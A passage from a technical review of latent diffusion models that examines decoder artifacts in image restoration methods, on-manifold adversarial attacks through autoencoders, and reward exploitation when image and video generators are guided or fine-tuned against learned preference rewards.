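One is that the decoder has to handle clean estimates, which can be unlike the latents in its training data, especially early in sampling.

The other flaw concerns the decoder's Jacobian, through which the pixel gradient reaches the latent. A decoder can produce accurate images and still have a Jacobian that gives poor directions, because training optimizes only the accuracy of the images. The flaws reinforce each other, since the Jacobian is even less predictable at an unfamiliar latent.

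Raphaeli and colleagues recorded the gradient of the measurement loss with respect to the clean estimate while Latent-DPS and PSLD restored faces. Early in sampling, the gradients contained a patch unrelated to the measurement. The patch persisted, and the finished image had a blob-shaped defect. From about $t=500$ onwards, a noise pattern dominated the gradients, and similar noise appeared in the finished image. PSLD's gluing term didn't prevent either defect.

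These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the defects are. The recordings also don't show whether blobs in the gradient cause blobs in the image or the reverse, because a gradient that corrected an existing blob would contain one too. SILO removes the decoder from the guidance, which is a stronger test.

### Comparing latents instead of pixels

SILO moves the measurement into latent space. The program encodes the measurement once, giving $w=E(y)$. A small network $H$, the learned latent operator, takes a clean estimate and predicts the latent that the degraded image would have. Guidance then follows the gradient

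$$\nabla_{z_t}\,\big\|w-H(z_{0|t},t)\big\|$$

which passes through $H$ and the diffusion network but never through the decoder. The program decodes only the finished latent.

To train $H$, Raphaeli and colleagues made degraded copies of clean photographs. They encoded each clean photograph, added noise to its latent and used the diffusion model to estimate the clean latent. They then trained $H$ to turn that estimate into the latent of the degraded copy. This gave $H$ the same kind of imperfect input in training as in restoration. Each kind of degradation needed its own network, which took about 28 hours to train on one graphics card.

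Their justification is that close latents decode to close images. They state it as

$$\|D(a)-D(b)\|^2\le C\,\|a-b\|^2$$

and say that some constant $C$ must exist because the decoder is differentiable. Differentiability alone doesn't guarantee one constant for all latents, although a smooth decoder has one on any bounded region. The size of $C$ matters more in practice. If $C$ is very large, two latents can be close and still decode to visibly different images.

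The tests used 1,000 faces at 512 by 512 pixels. Every method in the following table used the diffusion model and autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The values are FID scores.

| Task | Latent-DPS | With round-trip penalty | PSLD (gluing) | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 47.38 | 42.68 | 38.44 | 30.33 |
| 4× super-resolution | 34.44 | 30.71 | 29.63 | 26.51 |
| 8× super-resolution | 38.50 | 38.71 | 41.58 | 30.71 |
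| Missing central box | 49.56 | 49.89 | 50.84 | 21.04 |
| JPEG compression | 53.21 | 33.69 | – | 27.30 |

PSLD has no entry for JPEG because its gluing term requires a linear degradation. SILO had the best FID and LPIPS among these methods on every task. It was also faster, taking 148 seconds per image, compared with 331 for Latent-DPS and 390 for PSLD.

SILO was sometimes less accurate than Latent-DPS. On Gaussian blur, its PSNR was 26.55 decibels, against 28.00 for Latent-DPS. Its images also matched the measurement less closely. On 8× super-resolution, Raphaeli and colleagues shrank each restoration again and compared it with the shrunken original. Latent-DPS scored 38.73 decibels and SILO 32.41, so Latent-DPS had about a quarter of SILO's squared error. Guidance was meant to reduce this error, yet Latent-DPS's images looked less like real photographs. Shen and colleagues' failed indigo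 bird also combined a low loss with a bad picture. The loss there came from a neural classifier, but here it is a known formula, so a fooled classifier can't be the explanation.

The gluing term is a weakness when the measurement is noisy. When Raphaeli and colleagues raised the noise from 0.01 to 0.03 on 8× super-resolution, FID rose from 41.58 to 61.99 for PSLD but only from 38.50 to 39.61 for Latent-DPS and from 30.71 to 32.77 for SILO. The gluing term inserts the noisy measurement into the image before encoding it, so it probably pulls the latent towards the noise. PSLD may have been at a disadvantage, because Raphaeli and colleagues reused its settings from 4× super-resolution. But Song and colleagues also saw artifacts in PSLD's images when the measurement was noisy.

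### Blur from pixels, noise from latents

Song and colleagues keep the decoder in the loop but use it less often. Their method, ReSample, replaces the single guidance step with a full optimization, which they call hard data consistency:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|y-A(D(z))\|^2$$

The optimization starts from the current clean estimate to search for a nearby latent that fits the data. The program skips it at the start of sampling, when the estimate is poor, then runs it about every tenth step. Each optimization stops once the loss reaches the expected noise level, because reducing the loss to zero would also fit the noise.

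The optimized latent has no noise, but the diffusion network expects a noisy one. Simply adding noise would discard what the sampler had already worked out. ReSample instead draws the next latent from a Gaussian distribution centred on a compromise between $\hat z$ and the ordinary next sample $z_t'$:

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat z+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,z_t'}{\sigma_t^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

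A larger $\sigma_t^2$ gives more weight to the measurement and less to the diffusion model. Song and colleagues found that larger values brought out more fine detail but could add noise.

Pixel optimization decodes the clean estimate, adjusts the image until it fits the measurement, and encodes the result. It produced smooth, blurry images with the right overall content. Optimizing the latent directly produced sharper images with fine detail, but they were noisy.

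Song and colleagues suggest that the encoder causes the blur by introducing errors when it encodes the adjusted image. The degradation may also contribute. If the measurement is blurred, the gradient over pixels is blurred too, so pixel optimization cannot add sharp edges. Latent optimization can, because changing one latent number changes the texture of a whole decoded patch, but it can just as easily use that texture to fit noise. Song and colleagues describe these differences but do not measure them separately.

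ReSample optimizes pixels early on, when only the broad content matters and speed is useful, and optimizes the latent near the end to recover detail. According to Raphaeli and colleagues, the pixel stage is also meant to avoid blobs.

When restoring 100 celebrity faces shrunk by a factor of 4, ReSample reached a PSNR of 30.45 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.144. Latent-DPS, with the same kind of latent model, reached 26.83 and 0.272. A large part of Latent-DPS's error on this task therefore comes from how it uses the decoder, not from limits on the images the decoder can produce.

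Song and colleagues' test on chest CT scans adds to the evidence against relying on the decoder's gradient. They added the Latent-DPS step to ReSample at different strengths. A low strength raised PSNR slightly, from 31.64 to 31.73 decibels. At the greatest strength, PSNR fell to 31.04 decibels, and the measurement loss, which this step is supposed to lower, was about 27 times higher than without it. An uninformative Jacobian is only one possible cause, since too large a step can overshoot in any curved problem.

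The rankings are less stable than either paper suggests. On Gaussian blur, Song and colleagues measured a worse LPIPS for PSLD than for Latent-DPS, 0.323 against 0.205, even after tuning PSLD with its original authors. Raphaeli and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.288 for PSLD and 0.327 for Latent-DPS. ReSample did well in its own paper, but its FID was 131.75 on 8× super-resolution when Raphaeli and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion. They acknowledge that its settings may not have suited the new model. On Gaussian blur, the adapted version had an FID of 29.61, slightly better than SILO's 30.33 with the same diffusion model.

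### How sturdy are the encoder and decoder?

Some of the damage is loss of detail that occurs even without guidance. Raphaeli and colleagues encoded and decoded 1,000 face photographs with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The average PSNR was 31.23 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 brightness levels out of 255. The autoencoder reconstructed blurred versions of the photographs far more accurately, at 46.03 decibels, so it mostly loses fine detail and keeps the broad shapes.

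The round trip also removed some random noise. When noise was added to the blurred photographs, their reconstructions were closer to the noise-free versions (40.93 decibels) than to the noisy ones (37.57). This supports the idea that the autoencoder acts as a filter. But guidance follows a gradient rather than adding random noise, so it can produce the particular small changes that an encoder or decoder amplifies.

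Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) showed this weakness in encoders in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, where they made small changes to images so that an autoencoder reconstructed them as different images. The encoder matters to PSLD because every gluing step encodes an image assembled from two sources, and the gradient passes back through the encoder.

The decoder has the corresponding weakness wherever a small latent change produces a large image change. Latent-DPS's noisy images were an early sign of a problem in 2023, as were the artifacts Zirvi and colleagues saw in PSLD with a large step. Raphaeli and colleagues suggest redesigning autoencoders to lower the constant $C$, which limits how much a latent change can alter the image. Gropp and colleagues pursue a similar aim with isometric autoencoders, since a decoder that preserves distances has $C=1$.

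Newer autoencoders are more robust in some respects. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains its decoder on latents with added noise, which should help with the unfamiliar latents that SILO identifies. But an early clean estimate is an average, and it differs from a real latent less randomly than a noised latent does. *ReFlowSET* (2026) tested FLUX.2's autoencoder and found that it loses much less detail in encoding and decoding than Stable Diffusion 2.1's. Neither result shows that the decoder's Jacobian has become more reliable for guidance.

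### What a round-trip penalty removes

The round-trip penalty works best against latent changes that the decoder ignores. Suppose adding $v$ to a latent $z$ has no effect on the decoded image. The encoder returns the same latent with or without the change, so if $z$ was a fixed point, the penalty rises from 0 to $\|v\|^2$. Guidance with the penalty pulls the latent back toward $z$, which makes the diffusion network's next input more like its training data.

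In Raphaeli and colleagues' tests, adding the penalty to Latent-DPS improved both PSNR and LPIPS on all five tasks. The LPIPS gain was large for JPEG compression (from 0.373 to 0.268) and small for the missing box (from 0.368 to 0.356). FID improved on Gaussian blur, 4× super-resolution and JPEG. On the other two tasks it was worse by 0.2 and 0.3, differences too small to be meaningful in a single run. In those two tasks, the measurement leaves large parts of the face or most of its fine detail to be invented, and the penalty doesn't help choose between realistic and unrealistic inventions.

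The penalty also can't remove a defect that survives decoding and re-encoding. If the decoder draws a blob and the encoder records it accurately, the latent is a fixed point and the penalty is zero. A better autoencoder makes this more likely, and for a perfect one the penalty is zero at every latent, as in Rout and colleagues' linear model.

Even where the penalty is positive, its gradient depends on the decoder. With $r=z-E(D(z))$, the gradient of $R$ is

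$$2\,\big(r-J_D^\top J_E^\top r\big)$$

The first part pulls the latent towards its round-trip version, but the second passes through the Jacobians of both the encoder and the decoder. If the decoder's Jacobian produces blobs and noise in the measurement gradient, it can also produce them here. The penalty therefore reduces hidden drift in the latent and some of the noise and blur it causes. It does not remove blobs that the encoder can reproduce, restore detail lost in compression, or correct plausible but wrong content.

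## Can an update that stays within the decoder's range still exploit the reward?

A decoder limits which images can appear, but it doesn't affect how accurately the reward scores them. Let $R$ be the reward and $Q$ the quality that its designers meant it to measure. Guidance through a decoder searches for a latent $z$ with a high $R(D(z))$. This reliably raises quality only if a higher $R$ also means a higher $Q$ among the decodable images that the search can reach, and training an autoencoder does nothing to ensure that. In the earlier two-pixel example, the filter kept the brightening whether the user wanted it or it came from a quirk of the reward network.

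A reward can be inaccurate even on ordinary images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* points out that designers usually build each reward to capture one aspect of an image, such as its aesthetic appeal or how well it matches the prompt. An aesthetic reward could score a beautiful photograph of the wrong animal above a dull photograph of the right one, and a decoder can produce both images.

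A network can also be wrong about what it was trained to recognize, even in images that look natural. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers.

### Fooling a classifier without leaving the manifold

An ordinary adversarial attack may change the pixels in any direction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, considered attacks that have to stay on the image manifold. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image $\tilde x$ that a classifier $f$ gets wrong, $f(\tilde x)\neq y$, although the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true data distribution:

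$$p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\quad\text{for every other label }y'$$

The second condition excludes attacks that change the content itself. If an attack turns a handwritten 5 into a proper 6, a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues encode a real image and look for a small latent change $\zeta$ that increases the classifier's loss on the decoded result:

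$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\big(f(D(E(x)+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

The gradient runs from the classifier through the decoder to the latent, as it does when a reward guides a latent diffusion model. Unlike guidance, the search starts from a real image and strictly limits how far the latent can move. Stutz and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each class to keep the label from changing.

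One of their datasets consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known program, so they had the exact manifold instead of a learned approximation. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples onto it, they almost always recovered the original image, so the pixel attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. A perfect projection would undo such attacks almost completely, which is what autoencoder projection is supposed to do for guidance.

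But the latent search also succeeded, although on-manifold examples were much harder to find. It might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover in a clothing picture. Most of the examples on celebrity faces were not very realistic. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their autoencoders, whose outputs did not always lie on the true manifold.

They argue that on-manifold examples are ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new images from the same distribution. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell, while the success of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. If rewards behave similarly, a more accurate reward model should leave fewer errors for guidance to exploit through a decoder. But the experiment doesn't establish this for strong guidance,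 which can move samples far from any image in the reward model's training data.

Later results differ on how serious the problem is. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites evidence that on-manifold examples can fool even networks trained to resist pixel attacks. But *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), which also used images from a known, differentiable process, found that attacks on the latent had only limited success. Large moves in latent space could even make an image easier to classify. An exact generator may therefore offer protection, but image autoencoders are learned approximations. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) notes that the true manifold is unknown in practice, so attacks must approximate it with a generative model or with the main directions in which the data vary.

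### An attack through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder let researchers try the same idea on varied photographs. In *Latent Magic*, Zheng (2023) found that changing the autoencoder's latents fooled classifiers about as often as changing pixels did. Some of the latent changes were almost invisible even though they exceeded the usual limit on pixel differences.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,000 ImageNet images. They optimized each image's latent to make a source network misclassify the decoded result, with a penalty for pixel changes larger than 16/255. They averaged the loss over random resizes and crops so that the attack wouldn't depend on one exact image size. They then tested the attacked images on nine networks, including the source. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged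 over the tested networks. The last two columns are averages over five defences, including networks trained on adversarial examples and programs that try to clean the image first.

| Source network | Latent attack | Best earlier attack | Latent attack, with defences | Best earlier attack, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 53.5 |
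| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 53.2 |

Including the source network raises every method's average, but the latent attack still leads without it. Its averages over the other eight networks are 88.7, 91.5 and 98.3 percent, against 82.2, 89.4 and 76.7 for the best earlier attacks. The gains were largest on vision transformers, whose design differs greatly from that of the three source networks. With ResNet-50 as the source, the latent attack fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.5 percent for the best earlier attack. A second reward model might likewise share the first one's errors, even if it supplied no gradients.

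The latent attack's changes were also smoother. Shaar and colleagues measured how quickly the changes varied within 100 of the images and found mostly broad, gradual patterns, often on the main object. They suggest that such patterns are harder to separate from the image itself, which would explain why cleaning removed them less well.

One of the cleaning methods, DiffPure, adds a little noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. When ResNet-50 was the source model, 63.9 percent of the latent attacks still succeeded after DiffPure, compared with at most 35.5 percent for any earlier attack method. A guided sampler does something similar when it adds noise back after an update and denoises again. The result suggests that these steps may not remove an exploit that came through the decoder.

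The decoder alone did not keep the images clean. Encoding and decoding without an attack fooled the classifiers only 10.2 percent of the time and gave an FID of 34.57. Optimizing the latent without other restrictions raised the success rate to 96.8 percent but worsened FID to 122.08. Shaar and colleagues therefore blurred the latent change at regular intervals to suppress artifacts. This blurring alone lowered FID to 85.00 and the success rate to 82.0 percent. More optimization steps strengthened the attack but worsened image quality.

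Part of the latent attack's advantage may come from making larger changes. If no pixel value changed by more than 16/255, PSNR would be at least 24.05 decibels. The attack's average PSNR was 22.3, 22.0 and 18.8 decibels for the three source networks, so its changes exceeded the soft limit of 16/255. The round trip through the autoencoder accounts for some of the error, since its PSNR was 26.0 decibels without any attack. With ResNet-50, the latent attack had about 2.9 times the squared error of P2FA, the earlier method with the best average in the table. Varying the limit from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected the success rate, which also suggests that the penalty had little effect.

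People noticed the changes as well. When Shaar and colleagues asked eight participants whether images were original or modified, the participants judged 91.5 percent of the clean images to be original, but only 19.0 percent of those from the latent attack, about the same as for one of the two pixel-based attacks. They judged 57.0 percent of the images from DiffAttack to be original, though DiffAttack fooled fewer classifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first method to use a diffusion model to make adversarial examples.

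These experiments support the idea that a decoder changes an exploit from fine static to smoother patterns that survive cleaning better, but they don't measure how often this happens in reward guidance. Shaar and colleagues edited real photographs and penalized large pixel changes, whereas guidance forms an entire image from noise. They also pushed classifiers away from a correct label, which may be easier than pushing a preference model towards a high score.

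### Preference rewards on diffusion models

Tests of noise optimization come closer to reward guidance. This method leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adjusts only its input noise. Each step generates a complete image, scores it, and uses the reward gradient to update the noise. With a latent diffusion model, every image is therefore an ordinary output of the denoiser and decoder. This is stricter than staying within the decoder's range, because the method never edits the latent directly.

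Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, found reward exploitation even when updates stay within the decoder's range. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, with 50 rounds of optimization per image. The rewards included an aesthetic score and two models of human preference, HPSv2 and PickScore. DNO, an existing noise-optimization method, produced oversaturated images that lost detail. When the prompt asked for a fly, DNO produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly. With a reward for darkness, it produced an almost black image without the white cat in the prompt.

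The diffusion model doesn't prevent this because random sampling and optimization select noise differently. An image that would almost never occur at random may still correspond to some noise vector, and the reward gradient can lead there. DNO tries to limit this by penalizing improbable noise. Zhai and colleagues show that tiny changes in the noise can produce very different images, so keeping the noise close to its starting point $z_0$ doesn't keep the image close to what the model would normally generate. They penalize the change in the image distribution instead:

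$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $z$ is the optimized noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. This divergence can't be computed for real images, so the penalty instead uses the difference between two sums of squared score lengths, one for each noise vector. As written, this substitute is weaker than the divergence because it is zero whenever the two sums match, even if the images are completely different, and it can be negative, which a KL divergence cannot.

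The substitute nevertheless worked in their tests. Human judges preferred MIRA's images to those of competing methods such as DNO in 80.3 percent of comparisons. On animal prompts, GPT-4o's judgments also gave MIRA a higher win rate than DNO, although MIRA's average aesthetic scores were lower. Some of DNO's extra reward therefore did not reflect better images.

Zhai and colleagues' argument rules out distance from the starting noise as a safeguard, but other penalties on the noise may still be useful. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimized latents for the aesthetic score and checked the images with two preference models not used in the optimization, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Without a penalty, both preference scores fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose. A penalty that kept the latent's statistics close to those of Gaussian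 noise prevented the decline. The two preference models could share some of the aesthetic model's errors, so their scores are weaker evidence than human judgments.

Updates passed through a decoder can still produce high-frequency artifacts. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes methods like DNO as converging on images that are adversarial examples against the reward model, often full of high-frequency noise. The paper presents a rival method, so it may emphasize DNO's failures, but Shaar and colleagues also had to suppress high-frequency artifacts in their latents.

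Fine-tuning with a preference reward causes similar problems. *DiT-Air* (2025) trained a latent diffusion model to raise its HPSv2 score and found that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. Stopping the training early reduced the problem, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this does not address the cause. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared two training methods with nearly the same PickScore and found that one won 70 percent of comparisons on image quality. *CoRe* (2026) reports exploitation with video rewards that score latents directly.

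None of these studies applied the same preference reward with and without a decoder. They show that exploitation is possible within the decoder's range, but not how much worse it would be outside that range.

### Too much guidance, even with a simple reward

The explanation so far has been errors in the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead blame the way programs estimate the guidance. In their Gaussian example, guided samples overshot the target and clustered too tightly even though the reward was a simple quadratic with no errors to exploit.

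For a reward $r$ and guidance strength $\lambda$, exact guidance follows the gradient of

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X)}\mid x_t\big]$$

where $X$ is a possible finished image. If a program replaces the average with one random draw at each step, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving $\lambda r(X)$. Over many small steps, the random differences between draws average out, so the program ends up following the gradient of $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(X)\mid x_t]$, which is a different quantity.

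Consider one direction in image space, and suppose that the possible finished images have mean $m$ and variance $v$ along it. Let the reward be $r(X)=-(X-a)^2$, where $a$ is the target. The gradients with respect to $m$ are

$$\text{exact: }\ -\frac{2\lambda(m-a)}{1+2\lambda v}\qquad\qquad\text{one draw: }\ -2\lambda(m-a)$$

The one-draw gradient is too strong by a factor of $1+2\lambda v$. When $v$ is large, some of the possible images already lie near the target. Exact guidance gives those images more weight, so it moves the mean less. The one-draw method pushes equally hard however uncertain the finished image is. With $\lambda=1$, its gradient is three times as strong as it should be when $v=1$, but only 2 percent too strong when $v=0.01$. Most of the excess therefore comes early in sampling, when the finished image is still uncertain.

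An autoencoder can't correct this error. Suppose the decoder is linear and preserves distances, and the latents are Gaussian. A quadratic reward on the decoded images is then also quadratic in the latent, up to a constant, so the same calculation applies. The guided latents have the same error, even though they all decode to images within the decoder's range.

Using one predictable endpoint instead of a random draw doesn't solve the problem. Flow map reward guidance follows the unguided model from $x_t$ to a finished image and uses the reward gradient there. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, in the Gaussian case, it never moves the mean past the target. But it multiplies a variance of $\sigma^2$ by $e^{-2\pi\lambda\sigma}$. With $\lambda=\sigma=1$, it leaves 0.2 percent of the variance, compared with 14 percent for the one-draw method, so the guided images would be almost identical along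 that direction.

These methods also have trouble moving between distinct kinds of image. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider data in two equally common, well-separated clusters, with a reward that is constant within each cluster but higher in one. The reward has no useful gradient, so these methods leave half the samples in the lower-reward cluster. Exact guidance would move nearly all of them to the higher-reward cluster if the difference in reward were large. Generating $n$ samples and keeping the one with the highest reward finds the higher-reward cluster with probability $1-2^{-n}$.

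### Damping the early steps

The formula for the excess also gives the correction, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward damping. Let $\tau$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. They replace the constant strength $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_\tau=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_\tau},\qquad v_\tau=\frac{\sigma^2(1-\tau)^2}{(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2\sigma^2}$$

where $v_\tau$ is the remaining variance in the finished image. With $\lambda=\sigma=1$, the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway through, and is 0.98 nine tenths of the way. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, this recovers exact guidance with no extra computation.

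A lower constant strength can't correct both the mean and the variance. With $\lambda=\sigma=1$, a constant of about 0.55 gives the right variance, but the mean moves 77 percent of the way to the target instead of two thirds. Damping also doesn't work for flow map reward guidance, where no single schedule corrects both terms of the update.

For images, nobody knows the correct variance, so $\sigma$ has to be tuned. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1 with ImageReward and with the colour and brightness rewards that had spoiled the fox and removed the welder. When the prompt described an archaeologist brushing old paper, undamped guidance produced an unnatural scene without a brush, and damping restored the brush. Another prompt asked for a picture split between a miner underground and his family at dinner. Undamped guidance ignored the split, and damping restored it.

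These tests used only four images per setting, and weaker guidance could explain much of the improvement. For the fox and the welder, Dandapanthula and Boffi used $\lambda=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The formula then gives a strength of 33 at the start and only 37 after four fifths of the process, so damping was almost the same as constant guidance at a third of the nominal strength. The lowest constant strength they tried on those two prompts was 50. They also rescaled each guidance gradient to unit length, which isn't part of the theory.

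Another test used 20 images per setting and a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the sign was clearly legible. The average reward was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with undamped guidance and 0.83 with damping. Undamped guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, so this case doesn't fit the definition of reward exploitation. The difference between damped guidance and no guidance could be due to chance. Choosing the best of 16 images gave about 0.90 without guidance and 0.91 with damping, so selection worked about as well as following the gradient, but it required generating more images.

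The estimator explanation can't account for every kind of exploitation. Shaar and colleagues fooled classifiers without a diffusion model, so there was no average over finished images to estimate. Even exact guidance can exploit errors in the reward, because it samples from the model's distribution reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$. Suppose one in 1,000 unguided images has a flaw that wrongly raises $\lambda r$ by 7. Exact guidance multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^7$, or about 1,100, so roughly half of the guided images would have it. Perfect damping wouldn't change that proportion, and neither would a perfect autoencoder if the flawed images lay on the manifold.

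## What happens when the reward reads latents without decoding them?

If a decoder protects generated images from reward exploitation, computing the reward without it should make exploitation worse. Latent reward models offer a way to check this because they score a latent directly, so the reward gradient reaches the latent without passing through the decoder. Only the finished image or video needs decoding. Researchers developed these models mainly to save memory and computing time, and most experiments use them to fine-tune a generator rather than to guide its sampling.

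### What a latent reward model reads

A latent reward model takes a latent, often with the text prompt, and returns a score. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) describes one for the video model Wan. For a clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, Wan's latent has about 2.1 million numbers, compared with about 97 million in the decoded clip.

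Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to build a reward model that scores image latents without decoding them. The model adds some noise to a latent and runs it through 12 layers of the diffusion network, and a small added network turns features from those layers into a score. They trained it on about 800,000 pairs of images, each labeled with the better one. It agreed with the labels on four test sets 71.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.8 percent for HPSv3, a vision-language model that scores pixels.

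In a fine-tuning step at 1024 by 1024 pixels, Liu and colleagues' reward needed 51.4 percent less peak memory than HPSv3. Part of the saving comes from not storing the decoder's activations, and part comes from building the reward on a smaller network, with 2 billion parameters instead of HPSv3's 7 billion.

Many latent rewards still learn from decoded images. *DOLLAR* (2024) trains them to reproduce HPSv2 and PickScore scores, and reports that they converge within 2,000 to 3,000 iterations. To score partly denoised videos, *LatSearch* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) decodes and scores the finished videos, then gives each unfinished latent a share of the final score based on its similarity to the finished latent. A latent reward made this way can reproduce the pixel reward's errors and add its own. *DOLLAR* compares predicted and true scores on training samples, which is weak evidence of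 accuracy on the unusual latents that optimization might produce.

### Fine-tuning Wan2.1 against a fixed latent reward

The clearest failures come from *CoRe*, which fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. The reward was a small network attached to the video generator's eighth block. It was first trained on pairs of videos in which one was preferable to the other, following the method of *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025), and then kept fixed. Each update generated a latent, scored it, and changed the generator's weights along the reward gradient.

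In one run, nothing tied the generator to real videos. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like artifacts by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

Another run added an anchor, which means that the generator also kept training on real videos with its original loss. Exploitation was slower but did not stop:

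| Updates | Reward | Motion score | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The motion score and imaging quality come from VBench, a set of automatic video tests. The motion score is the percentage of videos that VBench counts as moving, and these percentages match 49, 39 and 20 videos out of 72. So the number of moving videos fell by more than half, while imaging quality fell by only about 5 percent.

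The damage differed between runs. In another fixed-reward run, the motion score was close to its starting value after 500 updates, but imaging quality had dropped to 60.01. *CoRe* also plots the reward over 2,500 updates with an anchor and finds no clear upward trend, so the steady rise in the table may partly reflect the choice of checkpoints.

*CoRe* attributes the failure to "distributional escape", in which the generator moves to latents unlike any in the reward's training data. In one fixed-reward run, real and generated latents were almost completely separate in the features the reward uses. Only 1.3 percent of a sample's nearest neighbours belonged to the other group, and the generated latents had uniformly high scores. But escape can't explain the whole gap in scores. In the anchored run, generated latents scored 0.666 on average before fine-tuning, against 0.551 for real ones. After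 1,000 updates, the averages were 0.781 for generated latents and 0.540 for real ones.

### Does the missing decoder explain the collapse?

*CoRe* gives three reasons why exploitation is so fast in latent space. Latents are continuous, so small changes can move the score. The gradient has a short path to the generator, through a single denoising step and layers the generator shares with the reward. Finally, the reward is "unshielded", because it receives the generator's latent without a decoder in between.

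Latents and pixel values are both continuous, and *CoRe* is contrasting latents with the discrete words of a language model. A more specific problem is that the reward shares layers with the generator. Freezing the reward holds only the small network on top constant, while every generator update changes the layers beneath it. The score could therefore rise partly because the reward's features have changed. A reward with separate weights would avoid this problem, whether it reads pixels or latents.

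The shield claim is plausible for latent changes that barely affect the decoded image. A pixel reward usually has a weak gradient towards such a change, but a latent reward may be highly sensitive to it. The latent reward's score can then rise while the image hardly changes.

The failures in *CoRe* were easy to see, though. The altered latents decoded into blur, grids and motionless scenes, so the decoder did not suppress these changes. A pixel reward would have prevented them only if its training led it to give such videos low scores. *CoRe* does not include a run with a pixel reward, so it can't show how much skipping the decoder contributed to the failures.

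Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, come closer to a test, and their results suggest the opposite. They trained a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images in two to four steps and to maximize a preference reward. They either sent the gradient of a pixel reward through the decoder or replaced that reward with a latent proxy, a network that learned to rank latents as the pixel reward ranked the decoded images. The table gives results for four-step images. The HPSv2.1 scores are averages over four prompt categories, and higher is better.

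| Reward | FID, through decoder | FID, latent proxy | HPSv2.1, through decoder | HPSv2.1, latent proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 42.69 | 17.20 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| PickScore | 22.02 | 16.27 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 25.11 | 17.52 | 34.0 | 28.2 |

The fast model trained without a reward had an FID of 19.05 and an average HPSv2.1 score of 20.2. ImageReward filled the images with high-frequency noise when its gradient passed through the decoder, and the latent proxy removed this noise. With all three rewards, the proxy brought FID below that of the model trained without a reward.

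The proxy also raised HPSv2.1 less, by 6.7 points instead of 11.4 with ImageReward, so weaker optimization may explain some of the improvement in FID. A larger difference from *CoRe* is that Li and colleagues retrained the proxy at every iteration on the generator's latest latents, and included latents of real images in the training pairs. A fixed proxy might have failed as badly as the fixed reward in *CoRe*.

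Isolating the decoder's effect would require training a latent proxy to match a pixel reward, freezing both, and running the same optimization with each. The resulting images would then be compared at equal scores from a judge that neither run had used. None of these papers reports such a test. Still, the noise from ImageReward is another case of high-frequency artifacts appearing even though the gradient passed through a decoder.

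Liu and colleagues compared their latent reward with HPSv3, using the same fine-tuning procedure for both. Over 150 updates, PickScore, which neither run optimized, rose faster with the latent reward, and they saw no obvious exploitation. The two rewards are very different networks, and 150 updates may be too few to reveal a problem, but removing the decoder evidently doesn't always cause immediate collapse.

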